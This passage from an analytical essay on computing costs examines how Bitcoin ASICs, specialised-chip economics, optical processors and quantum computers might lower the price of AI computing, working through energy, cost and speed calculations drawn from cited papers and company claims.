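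Once miners had ASICs, better design added little. Of the 510-fold gain from the first ASICs to those of 2016, transistors account for 307-fold and design for 1.7-fold. Design contributed no gain over the last two years of the record. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the effect of a new type of chip a "non-recurring boost". According to a post by SIGARCH, the professional society for computer architects, SHA-256 leaves designers few choices, so they had little left to improve after a handful of one-time optimisations.

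The 307-fold gain from transistors was a one-off as well. The first ASIC makers used an obsolete process, then moved from 110 to 28 nanometres in 15 months. Under Moore's law, with transistor density doubling every two years, that change would take about eight years. The makers could move so quickly because other companies had already built the factories. CoinDesk reported that by late 2014 most were using the newest processes available and progress was slowing. From then on, their transistors could improve only as fast as everyone else's.

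A new kind of hardware that starts out on an old manufacturing process might similarly catch up by moving to newer ones. AI accelerators can't, because they already use the newest processes.

### When a specialised chip pays

This happened to Bitcoin and not to most other software because mining is so well suited to a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, list four properties that favour such chips. The work splits into many parts that can run at once, its steps are regular, it rarely needs data from memory, and it can use numbers with few digits. Mining fits the first three almost perfectly, because every guess is independent and follows the same steps, and the chip needs hardly any outside data. A faster circuit therefore speeds up the whole job, whereas a chip running a language model often has to wait for data from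 memory.

A specialised chip must also repay its design cost, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $30 million on an older process and $80 million on the newest. Their model compares one specialised chip with the series of general-purpose chips that the same money would buy. The specialised chip is the better choice if

speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The speed-up is how many times faster it is than today's general-purpose chip. T is the number of years the series would last, and r is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips.

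Suppose a company makes 167,000 specialised chips. Each costs $230, made up of $50 for manufacturing and $180 for its share of the design cost. A general-purpose chip costs $100 and lasts four years, so $230 would buy 2.3 of them, enough for 9.2 years if used in succession. If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, their average performance over that time is ten times that of the first, so the specialised chip has to be ten times as fast as the first to break even.

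| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The 48% and 8% columns use the rates at which CPUs improved in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013, according to American price statistics. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this slowdown made specialised chips attractive. When CPUs were improving quickly, a buyer could get most of the benefit of a specialised chip by waiting for better CPUs.

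The exact volumes are somewhat doubtful. With 27,000 chips and a tenfold speed-up, the model spreads the cost of a specialised chip over 46 years of use, and no one keeps a processor that long. It also assumes that the buyer uses one general-purpose chip at a time. A miner or a data centre can run many side by side, so the specialised chip only has to do more computing for the same money. On that basis, and with the same cost figures, a chip with a tenfold speed-up breaks even at about 32,000 units, and one with Bitcoin's thousandfold speed-up at about 300. By the time ASICs appeared, miners were comparing them with GPUs and FPGAs, which were much harder to beat than a CPU.

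Lack of demand was unlikely to hold back Bitcoin mining chips. Mining consumed electricity at a rate of about 73 terawatt-hours a year in the autumn of 2018, more than Austria, according to the estimate that Fuchs and Wentzlaff cite. Miners also had almost no software to rewrite. Thompson and Spanuth assume that adapting software to a new chip costs $11 per line of code, or about $500 million for a program as large as Microsoft Office. IBM, Sony and Toshiba jointly developed the Cell processor, which was first widely used in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was difficult to program.

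AI shares some of Bitcoin's advantages. Suppose a new accelerator cost $3 billion to develop and $6,400 to make, like Nvidia's B200, and was ten times faster than its rival. By the side-by-side comparison, it would break even at about 25,000 chips. A single one-gigawatt site holds some 450,000, so the market is large enough. But a newcomer would struggle to run whole programs ten times faster than existing chips, which are improving by 49% a year. When CPUs improved at almost exactly that rate, waiting for a faster CPU was better than building a specialised chip.

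AI has also already had part of its one-time gain from more specialised chips. Nvidia's figures, which Thompson and Spanuth reproduce, show that an early image-recognition network ran more than 35 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU. Google claimed that its first TPU was worth seven years of Moore's law, which would fall just short of a ten-year break. *Transformative AI and Compute* argues that much more could follow if the field settled on one architecture and built chips for it alone, but notes that AI, unlike mining, has no single function to put into silicon. I think this is a real possibility but a serious financial risk, because researchers keep changing their models and a chip built for only one of them could be obsolete before it had repaid its design cost.

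### How often trends break

These two cases were chosen because they were dramatic, so they can't show how common such breaks are. AI Impacts tried to find out by collecting 21 case studies and measuring 38 trends in them, from the size of ships to the power of explosives. It found a sudden jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of the trends, and one equal to at least a hundred years in 15. Many of these jumps rest on sparse data, so AI Impacts counts only ten events as both large and robust.

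The ten include the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the atomic bomb. They have no single cause. The *Great Eastern* resulted from greater effort, as its builders made a far larger ship than anyone had before. The telegraph and the bomb each relied on a physical principle that their predecessors had not used, as optical and quantum computers would.

AI Impacts' researchers thought of some of their trends themselves and offered a bounty for others, so they mostly studied technologies that someone already suspected of a sudden leap. They have acknowledged this bias and said that a random sample would have been better. They found a large and robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends, but the share for technology in general is probably much lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at fifty technologies and found a "big" discontinuity in 12.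 If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the share would be 8%. Both the label "big" and the figure of a third are judgement calls.

These shares also cover the whole history of each trend, which is centuries long for some of them. If the average trend lasted one century, 32% would correspond to a chance of about 4% per decade, and 8% to slightly less than 1% per decade.

Even those figures may be too high for the price of computing. When a trend has barely moved for decades, a modest improvement can equal a century of progress at the earlier rate. A 3.6-fold fall was enough in the 1940s data, but at computing's long-run rate a century of progress would be a trillionfold fall. All ten events were also records of performance, such as size, speed or explosive power, and a record can be set regardless of cost. ENIAC's generation of machines set speed records years before they made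 computing cheap.

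## Optical processors

An optical processor uses light instead of transistors for part of its arithmetic. Nearly all current designs only multiply a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a table of numbers), which is the main operation in a neural network. They are attractive mainly because their energy per operation falls as the processor gets larger, while in an ordinary chip it stays about the same. Several companies and universities have built working examples, but all are small, and the one with the best-documented energy use still needs more energy per operation than a current GPU.

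### How light multiplies

The brightness of a beam of light can represent a number, and a filter can multiply that number by blocking some of the light. If a filter lets through half of the light, a beam of brightness 6 comes out at 3, so the filter has multiplied 6 by 0.5. A second beam of brightness 4 passes through a filter that lets through a quarter of the light and comes out at 1. If both beams land on the same detector, it registers the sum of the products, 3 + 1 = 4, which completes two multiply-accumulates.

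To multiply a vector of N numbers by an N × N matrix, a typical machine goes through five steps:

1. It reads the N input numbers from electronic memory, and N digital-to-analog converters turn them into voltages.
2. Each voltage sets the brightness of one beam.
3. Lenses or waveguides (channels that guide light across a chip) split each beam into N copies. Each copy passes through its own element, whose transparency represents one weight of the matrix.
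4. N detectors each collect the light from N elements and produce a current proportional to the total.
5. Amplifiers strengthen the currents, and N analog-to-digital converters turn them back into digital numbers for the memory to store.

Many optical chips apply the weights with interferometers instead of filters. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half and recombines them. The halves reinforce each other if they arrive in step and cancel out if they arrive half a wavelength apart, so the delay controls how much light leaves by each exit. *Silicon Photonic Phase Shifters and Their Applications*, a review, describes an early optical neural network built from 56 interferometers, each with a small heater to set the delay. Other designs give each input its own wavelength, a method that *Photonic matrix multiplication lights up photonic accelerator and beyond* lists alongside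 interferometers.

Brightness can't be negative, but about half the weights in a neural network are. Interferometers can represent a minus sign by shifting the light wave half a wavelength. Machines that use only brightness have to process the positive and negative weights separately and subtract one result from the other. If the inputs can be negative too, one multiplication becomes four.

### What light does badly

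Light beams normally pass through each other unchanged, so it is hard to make one beam control another. An all-optical neural network would need that control for the nonlinear step after most of its multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Most designs do this step electronically, so they have to convert the data back into electrical signals after each layer.

Light is also hard to store. An optical processor therefore keeps its data in ordinary electronic memory, with the usual costs of fetching it.

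High precision takes a lot of energy for two reasons. Light arrives as separate photons at random times, so a detector that should receive n photons typically receives about √n too many or too few. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore √n, and each extra bit of precision takes four times as much light. The converters also use more energy. In *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023), the energy of an analog-to-digital conversion doubles with each extra bit, from 3.2 picojoules at 7 bits to about 100 at 12. AI's move towards numbers with fewer bits helps optical processors, as the optical-computing company Lightmatter points out in *A New Kind of Computer*.

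### Why size matters

An N × N array performs N² multiply-accumulates each time light passes through it, but it needs only N conversions on the way in and N on the way out. Anderson and colleagues collected energy figures for the best components they could find, all running at 10 billion samples a second. Each input takes 2.4 picojoules to read from on-chip memory and 10 to convert, and the modulator adds almost nothing. Each output takes 2.4 picojoules to amplify, 3.2 to convert and 2.4 to write back. That comes to about 20.4 picojoules for one input and one output, so

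energy per multiply-accumulate = N × 20.4 pJ / N² = 20.4 pJ / N

The table compares the result with the 300 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) that Anderson and colleagues assume for Nvidia's A100 GPU.

| Array size (N) | Energy per multiply-accumulate | Advantage over 300 fJ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 319 fJ | none |
| 128 | 159 fJ | 1.9-fold |
| 1,000 | 20 fJ | 15-fold |
| 10,000 | 2 fJ | 147-fold |

The GPU figure, if anything, understates the energy a GPU uses. Microsoft researchers give a figure for more recent GPUs that works out at about 440 femtojoules for 8-bit numbers. But the formula covers only the energy used in moving inputs and outputs, and a real machine uses energy for other things too.

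The formula assumes that the weights are already in the array. Fetching an 8-bit weight from a separate memory chip takes 8 picojoules, so the array has to use each weight on 4,000 different inputs to bring that energy down to 2 femtojoules per operation. A liquid-crystal panel like the one Anderson and colleagues used also typically takes milliseconds to change its weights, and an array running at 10 gigahertz could process ten million vectors in one millisecond. Faster modulators exist, but they are much larger.

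On Anderson and colleagues' assumptions, the light takes about 0.005 femtojoules per operation in a 10,000-wide array. If the optics lost 99% of the light and the laser turned a fifth of its electricity into light, the energy per operation would rise to 2.3 femtojoules, which is more than the conversions use. Losses are worst in a mesh of interferometers, where light may have to pass through about as many interferometers as the mesh is wide. If each one lost 2%, about 8% of the light would get through a mesh 128 wide, and about two billionths through one 1,000 wide. A very large array would probably need a different layout, such as beams that cross open space between flat panels.

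Optical parts can't be much smaller than the wavelength of light, and most are far larger. Each of Lightmatter's 128 × 128 arrays, including its electronics, measures 14 by 25 millimetres, according to the magazine Physics World. At that density, a 10,000 × 10,000 array would cover about two square metres, the area of about thirty full-size silicon wafers. Panels are much denser, and a commercial one has several million pixels in a few centimetres.

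### The case for large models

Anderson and colleagues argue that language models are well suited to this kind of hardware because their matrices are already huge. They tested the idea on a small transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They ran roughly 10,000 of its dot products (sums of products, each giving one output number) on an optical bench that used the screen of a 2016 Google Pixel phone as its light source. The errors were small enough for the model to tolerate. In a simulation with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, the model predicted text almost as well as it did using numbers with more bits.

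They then made estimates for much larger models. Their imagined optical machine would use about 140 times less energy than the A100 for a model with 530 billion parameters, and about 8,500 times less for a hypothetical model with four quadrillion parameters.

The experiment tested only accuracy. The bench setup computed one dot product at a time, used only the 400 largest weights in the longer ones, and left the adding to a computer. The energy savings come entirely from the model of a machine that nobody has built. The 8,500-fold advantage is also uncertain, because the paper gives inconsistent values for the energy needed to hold the weights in place. The appendix puts it at 0.002 femtojoules per operation, though the power and speed given there imply 0.02, and a figure in the main text implies about 0.6. The highest value would reduce the 8,500-fold advantage to about 500-fold, but the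 140-fold advantage only to about 110-fold.

A more serious objection is that Anderson and colleagues assume the machine loads each weight once and keeps it forever. Their basic unit is an array of ten million weights, so a model with 70 billion parameters would need 7,000 of them. To keep them all busy at 10 gigahertz, the owner would have to process ten billion tokens a second. With less work than that, most of the hardware would sit idle, and the cost per operation would rise accordingly. A smaller machine would have to swap weights in and out, and Anderson and colleagues' own calculations show that the energy advantage shrinks once a model is much larger than the array.

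Swapping also reintroduces the memory limit that keeps a B200 to 57 tokens a second for a single user of that model. An optical processor that read its weights from the same memory would be no faster. Lightmatter concedes that data movement would still limit overall efficiency even if arithmetic took almost no energy.

Optical processors save less energy on attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the other tokens in its input. Both sides of these multiplications change with every input, so there are no fixed weights to leave in the array. In the 530-billion-parameter model, each comparison is also a dot product of only 160 numbers, so the energy of each conversion is spread over far fewer operations. At the component energies above, attention takes about 64 femtojoules per operation, only about five times less than the GPU uses.

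Anderson and colleagues assumed inputs of 2,048 tokens, for which attention is less than 2% of the arithmetic. At 200,000 tokens, which current models can handle, attention would be about 60% of the arithmetic, and the optical machine's overall advantage would fall from 140-fold to seven- or eightfold. This is a rough estimate, and the advantage would fall less with newer forms of attention that skip some comparisons.

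Conventional chips are also improving. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an optical machine might take ten years to develop, and they cite a trend of tenfold better energy efficiency every seven years, which implies a 27-fold gain for conventional chips over that time. If the optical machine did not improve too, its 140-fold advantage would shrink to about fivefold, though better memory and converters would also help it.

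### What people have built

Three optical machines appeared in *Nature* in 2025:

| | Lightmatter | Lightelligence (PACE) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Four of 128 × 128 | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Precision | 16-bit format with shared scale factors | 7.6 bits on average | 9-bit weights |
| Speed | 65.5 trillion operations a second | 3 nanoseconds per cycle | 20 nanoseconds per loop |
| Power | 78 W, plus 1.6 W of light | No figure | Estimate for a larger machine |
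| Tasks | Image recognition, text, Atari games | Ising problems | Small images, optimisation |

Lightmatter's machine is the closest to a practical AI processor. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues) describes how it runs standard neural networks. The main difficulty was precision, which the team handled by giving each block of numbers a common scale factor and amplifying the signal before conversion. The processor reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic on a standard set of small images, without retraining, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026).

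Its energy use is less impressive. The company's figures work out at 1.2 picojoules per operation. If the company counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as is usual, that is 2.4 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, about 15 times what the formula gives for a 128-wide array. The difference presumably comes from what the formula leaves out, including the circuits that keep each optical part stable as the temperature changes. The package contains 50 billion transistors. A rack of Blackwell GPUs uses about 1.3 picojoules per multiply-accumulate at its peak 16-bit rate, including the energy used by the rest of the servers.

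The processor also does little work for its size. Its four arrays cover about 1,400 square millimetres, while the B200's two dies cover roughly 1,600 and have a peak 16-bit rate 34 times higher. Optical parts use silicon from older manufacturing processes, which is cheaper, but probably not by enough to make up for this.

The electronics appear to limit the processor's speed. A matrix–vector product takes 200 picoseconds, according to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, but the quoted rate implies that each array starts a new one only every two nanoseconds. Lightmatter's team told Physics World that the design could grow to 512 × 512 on a single die, which would cut the conversion energy per operation to a quarter.

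*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lightelligence machine built for short delays. Its task is the Ising problem, which is to set many up-or-down switches so that they best satisfy a list of pairwise preferences. The machine repeatedly multiplies by the same matrix, so the optical array never has to reload its weights. Each round has to wait for the one before, so a GPU can't speed this up much by working in parallel. Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence say that it finished about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs.

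That advantage would not extend to most AI work. Lightelligence's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* gives a clock speed of one gigahertz. At that speed, the array's peak rate is about 8 trillion operations a second, less than 0.4% of a B200's. Lightelligence has since released a 128 × 128 version, *PACE 2*.

Microsoft's machine avoids most of the conversions. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues) describes how its detectors connect to analog circuits that perform the nonlinear step and drive the light sources again directly. The signal goes round this loop until it stops changing, and the machine converts it to digital form only at the end. If that takes ten rounds, each conversion serves ten times as many operations. But the machine can only run networks that apply the same layers repeatedly until the output stops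 changing.

The prototype holds 256 weights. When it recognises a handwritten digit, it does about 2,300 multiply-accumulates in the loop, while an ordinary computer does about 12,700 before and after that. Kalinin and colleagues estimate that a machine with 100 million weights would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, over a hundred times as many as a leading GPU. That machine would have to do about 16 million times as many operations per second as the prototype.

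University groups have also built complete systems. *Light Does the Maths* (Engineering World Company, 2026) reports on a processor from Heidelberg and the company Enlightra, described in *Nature Communications*. It seems to be a rack-mounted unit with nine inputs and three outputs. It shows that an optical processor can work with ordinary AI software, but it is far too small to save energy.

### What companies promise

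Companies' claims go well beyond these results. The British company Lumai says that its Iris Nova system runs language models with up to 70 billion parameters on 90% less power than GPUs. The blog Live in the Future lists the system's throughput as undisclosed, and without that figure it is impossible to calculate the energy used per token. Even if the system does the same work on 90% less power, computing would become only about 3% to 5% cheaper, because electricity is a small part of the total cost. Any larger saving would have to come from cheaper hardware.

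Neurophos, a start-up in Texas, promises more computing per chip. Jacobs reports in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that it plans a 1,000 × 1,000 array running at 56 gigahertz. The company says its modulators are about 10,000 times smaller than standard ones, so the array would fit into 25 square millimetres. The chip would perform 470 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, about ten times as many as Nvidia's Rubin GPU, at similar power.

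The energy claim is optimistic but not absurd. It implies about 4 to 9 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate, while Anderson and colleagues' figures, adjusted to 4-bit numbers, give roughly 10 for an array of this size. The speed is harder to explain, because one such array would perform only 112 × 10^15 operations a second. Reaching the projected speed would require several arrays or a different way of counting operations. Each array would also need 28 terabytes of input a second, over three times what a B200 can read from its main memory, so the chip would have to reuse data in its own memory. All these figures are projections, and mass production is several years away.

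The German company Q.ANT is closer to a product. In November 2026 it showed a language model running on an optical processor and an AMD GPU together. The optical processor computed Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves of different frequencies. *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (Peddie, 2026) reports that commercial systems should follow in the second half of 2027 and that developers have yet to evaluate the energy savings. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has started its own research on Q.ANT's hardware. Fakti.bg's *Light replaces current in computing* gives an initial estimate, made before any real-world tests, of up to 30-fold savings on some calculations.

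### Optical links

Light already has a large role in computing as a way of moving data. An optical link turns bits from one electronic chip into pulses of light and turns them back into electrical signals at another, without doing any arithmetic. Data centres buy such links in large numbers to connect their servers, and chip companies are now moving the links closer to the processors.

Optical links avoid most of the weaknesses of optical arithmetic. A receiver only has to detect whether a pulse is present, so precision hardly matters, and the link doesn't need to store anything or perform nonlinear steps. Light in a fibre loses little strength over the length of a building, whereas a fast electrical signal fades within a few metres of copper wire.

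News reports often confuse optical processors with optical links. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) covers a Peking University system that is actually an optical link between standard electronic chips. Lightmatter now puts links first. It opens its article on its optical processor by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips, and it promotes its optical link, Passage.

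Optical links will probably lower the price of computing sooner than optical arithmetic will, but the fall will be small. The network accounts for 17% of the cost, so even a free network would make computing only 1.2 times cheaper. Faster links could also reduce the time that processors spend waiting for data. If they raised utilisation from 40% to 60%, each dollar would buy 1.5 times as much computing. Both gains together would make computing 1.8 times cheaper, which equals about a year and a half of progress at the current rate for AI chips.

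### The four questions in numbers

Optical arithmetic directly affects the cost of the GPUs, which is 36% of the yearly total, and part of the electricity bill. The other costs per operation fall only if memory and networks keep up with the faster arithmetic.

The size of the gain is still speculative. Based on measured figures, Lightmatter's processor uses nearly twice as much energy per operation as a rack of GPUs, and far more silicon. Projections for machines that don't exist yet include ten times as much computing per chip and a 140-fold reduction in energy use.

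The share of the workload is limited too. Optical processors suit finished models, whose weights stay fixed, and in particular the stage when a model reads a long prompt, which is the use Neurophos has in mind. Training keeps changing the weights, and the changes are often too small for 8-bit numbers to record. If running finished models takes two-thirds of AI computing, an optical processor that could only do this would have the following effect:

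| Assumption | Overall fall in price | Years of progress at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs become free for running models | 1.3-fold | 0.7 |
| Every cost of running models falls tenfold | 2.5-fold | 2.3 |
| Running models becomes free | 3-fold | 2.8 |
| Every cost of all AI computing falls tenfold | 10-fold | 5.8 |

Even the last row falls well short of the 54-fold drop that would count as a ten-year break for AI chips. To reach it, an optical processor would also have to take over training, and cut the cost per operation of memory, networks and buildings as well as arithmetic.

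Factories and software are less of an obstacle for optical processors than for many new technologies. Existing chip factories can make most of the parts, and Lightmatter's processor runs programs written in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard AI tools. Producing optical chips in volume is harder. If a chip with Neurophos's tenfold advantage took three years to go on sale at the price of a GPU, progress in ordinary chips would reduce that advantage to threefold.

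## Quantum computers

Each step on a quantum computer is far slower and more expensive than a step on an ordinary chip, so quantum computers are worth using only for problems they can solve in far fewer steps. For a few of these problems, such as breaking a widely used type of encryption, the price of a solution could fall by a factor of billions. Nobody has found a comparable saving for neural networks.

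### Why each step costs more

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a weighted combination of the two, called a superposition. Describing n qubits together can take 2^n weights, or about 10^15 for 50 qubits. A gate, the basic operation of a quantum computer, acts on only a few qubits but can change all of these weights at once. However, measuring the n qubits gives only n ordinary bits, drawn at random according to the weights, and destroys the superposition. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the weights of the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this for only some problems.

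Noise also disturbs qubits easily. Designers often assume one error per thousand gates, while useful programs may need billions of gates. They therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, which the machine checks and corrects as it runs.

Error correction makes each step of a quantum computation slow. One such step is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are enough to build all ordinary arithmetic. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, estimated that each one would take about 170 microseconds on a machine with superconducting qubits. A few transistors do comparable work in less than a nanosecond.

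Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, imagined a quantum computer much better than any that exists, with 10,000 logical qubits that can all work at once and gates that take 10 microseconds. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 200 of these gates in a row, so the whole machine performs only about 10,500 multiplications a second, compared with 195 trillion for Nvidia's A100 chip. Better engineering will probably not reverse this. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American workshop, says current quantum technology is unlikely ever to overtake ordinary chips in speed per operation.

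### Two kinds of saving

The largest savings grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The best-known example is factoring. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number, typically 2,048 bits long. Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023) estimated in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare* that this would take an ordinary processor roughly 10^16 years. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm would need about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, according to *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), by Craig Gidney of Google. Doubling the length of the number would raise the gate count only about sixfold.

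*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) counts factoring as strong evidence for a quantum advantage because Shor's algorithm provably works and long efforts to find a fast classical method have failed, although nobody has proved that no such method exists. Simulating molecules and materials is the other main case. Their electrons are in superpositions, so an exact classical description can need exponentially many numbers, but a quantum computer can represent them with a modest number of qubits.

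Quadratic speedups are smaller but apply to many more problems. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps, so searching a trillion possibilities takes about a million steps. Related algorithms offer similar speedups for many optimisation problems and for Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity from random samples.

### When a quadratic saving pays

Suppose a classical machine needs N steps and performs R_c of them a second, while a quantum machine needs √N steps and performs R_q a second. They finish at the same time when

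N / R_c = √N / R_q, or √N = R_c / R_q

If a classical computer runs 10^15 steps a second and a quantum computer runs 10^4, which are close to Hoefler and colleagues' rates, the two take equally long on a problem that needs 10^11 quantum steps. Those steps take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. The classical computer is faster on any smaller problem. For the quantum computer to finish ten times sooner than the classical one, the problem has to be a hundred times larger than the one on which they tie, and the quantum computer then needs over three years.

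The two machines tie after a time of R_c / R_q². If the quantum machine were ten times faster, they would tie after little more than a day. At the quantum machine's original speed, using a thousand classical chips instead of one would delay the tie to 317 years.

Babbush and colleagues worked out a more general version. Their classical algorithm runs some short routine M^d times and their quantum algorithm runs it M times, so d = 2 is a quadratic saving. If one run takes t_Q on the quantum machine and t_C on the classical one, the tie comes after

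t_Q × (t_Q / t_C)^(1/(d−1))

The main example is simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes small random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. For a problem with 512 variables, one change takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum machine and 7 nanoseconds on one CPU core. The table shows how long both machines would have to run to finish at the same time.

| Saving | One CPU core | Classical work sped up 1,000-fold | Sped up a million-fold |
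|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the first row applies to known algorithms for this problem. In the easiest case that Babbush and colleagues could imagine, a routine of just 100 gates, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup would catch up with a single ordinary core after 2.4 hours. But the quantum computer would probably need thousands of ordinary cores to process its error checks. If 3,000 such cores worked on the problem instead, the quantum computer would take about a year to catch up.

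If Toffoli gates took a hundredth of the time, the 880 years in the table would shrink to 32 days. Better circuits would also help. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), which studied a calculation banks use to price the risk of default, agreed that quadratic speedups were unlikely to give an advantage on early machines, but its circuits made the outlook less bleak.

Hoefler and colleagues set a deadline of about two weeks and asked how complicated the repeated routine could be. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum machine has time for only 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication per run of the routine. A cubic speedup allows 45,800 operations and a quartic one 2.8 million. This comparison favours the quantum machine, because it compares a whole future quantum computer with one chip that a factory could make in 2023. Hoefler and colleagues therefore list many current approaches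 to training machine-learning models among the likely dead ends.

### The same calculation in dollars

The same calculation works for money, with steps per dollar in place of steps per second. If a classical machine performs D_c steps per dollar and a quantum machine performs D_q, the computation costs the same on both when √N = D_c / D_q. That cost is D_c / D_q² dollars.

Renting a quantum computer costs thousands of dollars an hour. AWS's *Amazon Braket Pricing* lists six machines at $2,500 to $7,000 an hour. IBM charges $96 a minute, or $5,760 an hour, and half that to customers who buy at least 5,200 minutes a year. These prices have hardly moved. IBM's basic rate is the same $1.60 a second that Choi and colleagues used in 2023, and IBM's *plans overview* states that the billing units introduced in November 2026 do not change the rate. IonQ's machine cost $7,000 an hour and QuEra's $2,500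 when AWS began renting out machines by the hour, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Braket Direct with dedicated quantum computing instances, access to experts*, and both prices are the same today. The price for Rigetti's has risen from $3,000 to $4,100, though customers now get a newer machine. Buyers get better hardware for the same money, but these machines are small and noisy.

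Suppose that a future error-corrected machine performs 10^4 logical steps a second and rents for $5,000 an hour, which works out at 7,200 steps per dollar. A current AI data centre performs about 1.5 × 10^18 steps per dollar, on the earlier estimate for a site with Blackwell GPUs. The two would cost the same for a problem that needs 2 × 10^14 quantum steps, which would cost $29 billion and take the quantum machine 660 years. This is much longer than the 116 days above because that calculation compared one quantum machine with one chip, and $5,000 an hour pays for more than 2,000 chips.

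If k rented quantum computers each search an equal share of N possibilities, each needs √(N/k) steps. The search finishes √k times sooner than it would on one machine, but costs √k times as much.

For the quantum machine to break even with ordinary chips at a cost of $1 million, it would have to rent for about $29 an hour, and the job would still take nearly four years. If the computing a dollar buys on ordinary chips keeps growing by 49% a year, the number of quantum steps a dollar buys has to grow by 22% a year to keep the break-even cost from rising.

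Choi and colleagues call it a "quantum economic advantage" when a quantum computer solves a problem faster than an equally expensive classical one. They estimated 10^8 operations per dollar for a 127-qubit IBM machine, counting one operation on every qubit in every cycle, and 10^14 for an Amazon server. With this millionfold gap, a quadratic speedup gives an advantage only in searches of more than 10^12 items. Error correction could widen the gap to 10^8, which would raise the threshold to 10^16.

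Their server has an ordinary CPU, however. A Blackwell site performs about 15,000 times as many operations per dollar on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. For work that suits AI chips, the gap is therefore about 10^10 even before error correction, and the threshold is around 10^20 items.

Choi and colleagues were also too optimistic about hardware. They extrapolated from IBM's plans that its systems would have 40,000 physical qubits by 2026 or 2027, but the processors IBM rents out in 2026 have just over a hundred.

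### The machines of 2026

Error correction has improved faster than the number of qubits has grown. In October 2026, Quantinuum reported tests on Helios, a machine that uses 98 electrically charged atoms as qubits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026) describes how the company built logical qubits in three sizes and used light to return atoms to their two working states when they slipped out. The largest logical qubit made about five errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

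The drop in errors as the logical qubits grew is more important than the record itself. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors fell about twelvefold when a logical qubit grew from 7 to 19 physical qubits, and again when it grew to 37. If that continues, Quantinuum expects to need about 30,000 physical qubits to make 100 logical qubits with one error per trillion operations. It plans to have a fully error-corrected machine by 2029.

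The record is only for storing information. A simple operation between two logical qubits still went wrong about seven times in 100,000. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses will need between 10^9 and 10^12 operations. The error rate would have to fall at least 70,000-fold for a program of 10^9 operations to run without a mistake. Helios also has room for at most two logical qubits, because each one takes 37 physical qubits.

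Machines with many more logical qubits protect each one less. Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026) reports that the company Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 physical ones. Quantinuum's earlier scheme, described in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), used ten physical qubits for each logical one. It reached about nine errors per million per round, but only after the researchers discarded the 0.4% of runs that looked least reliable.

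IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran 2,415 two-qubit operations on 70 logical qubits in July, with error rates about ten times lower than those of the physical qubits. The run took 15 minutes, and IBM says leading classical methods would take infeasibly long. The task was to produce random samples from a circuit designed to be hard to imitate, so the result has no practical use. Similar claims have failed before. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a quantum simulation of a magnetic material that beat brute-force classical methods, until other researchers reproduced it with cleverer classical methods.

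Speed is a separate problem. Babbush and colleagues expected machines based on charged atoms to be about a hundred times slower than superconducting ones, taking 17 milliseconds per Toffoli gate. At that speed, 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in sequence would take three and a half years. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) therefore measured how long its tests took on Helios as well as what the machine could run.

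### The falling cost of factoring

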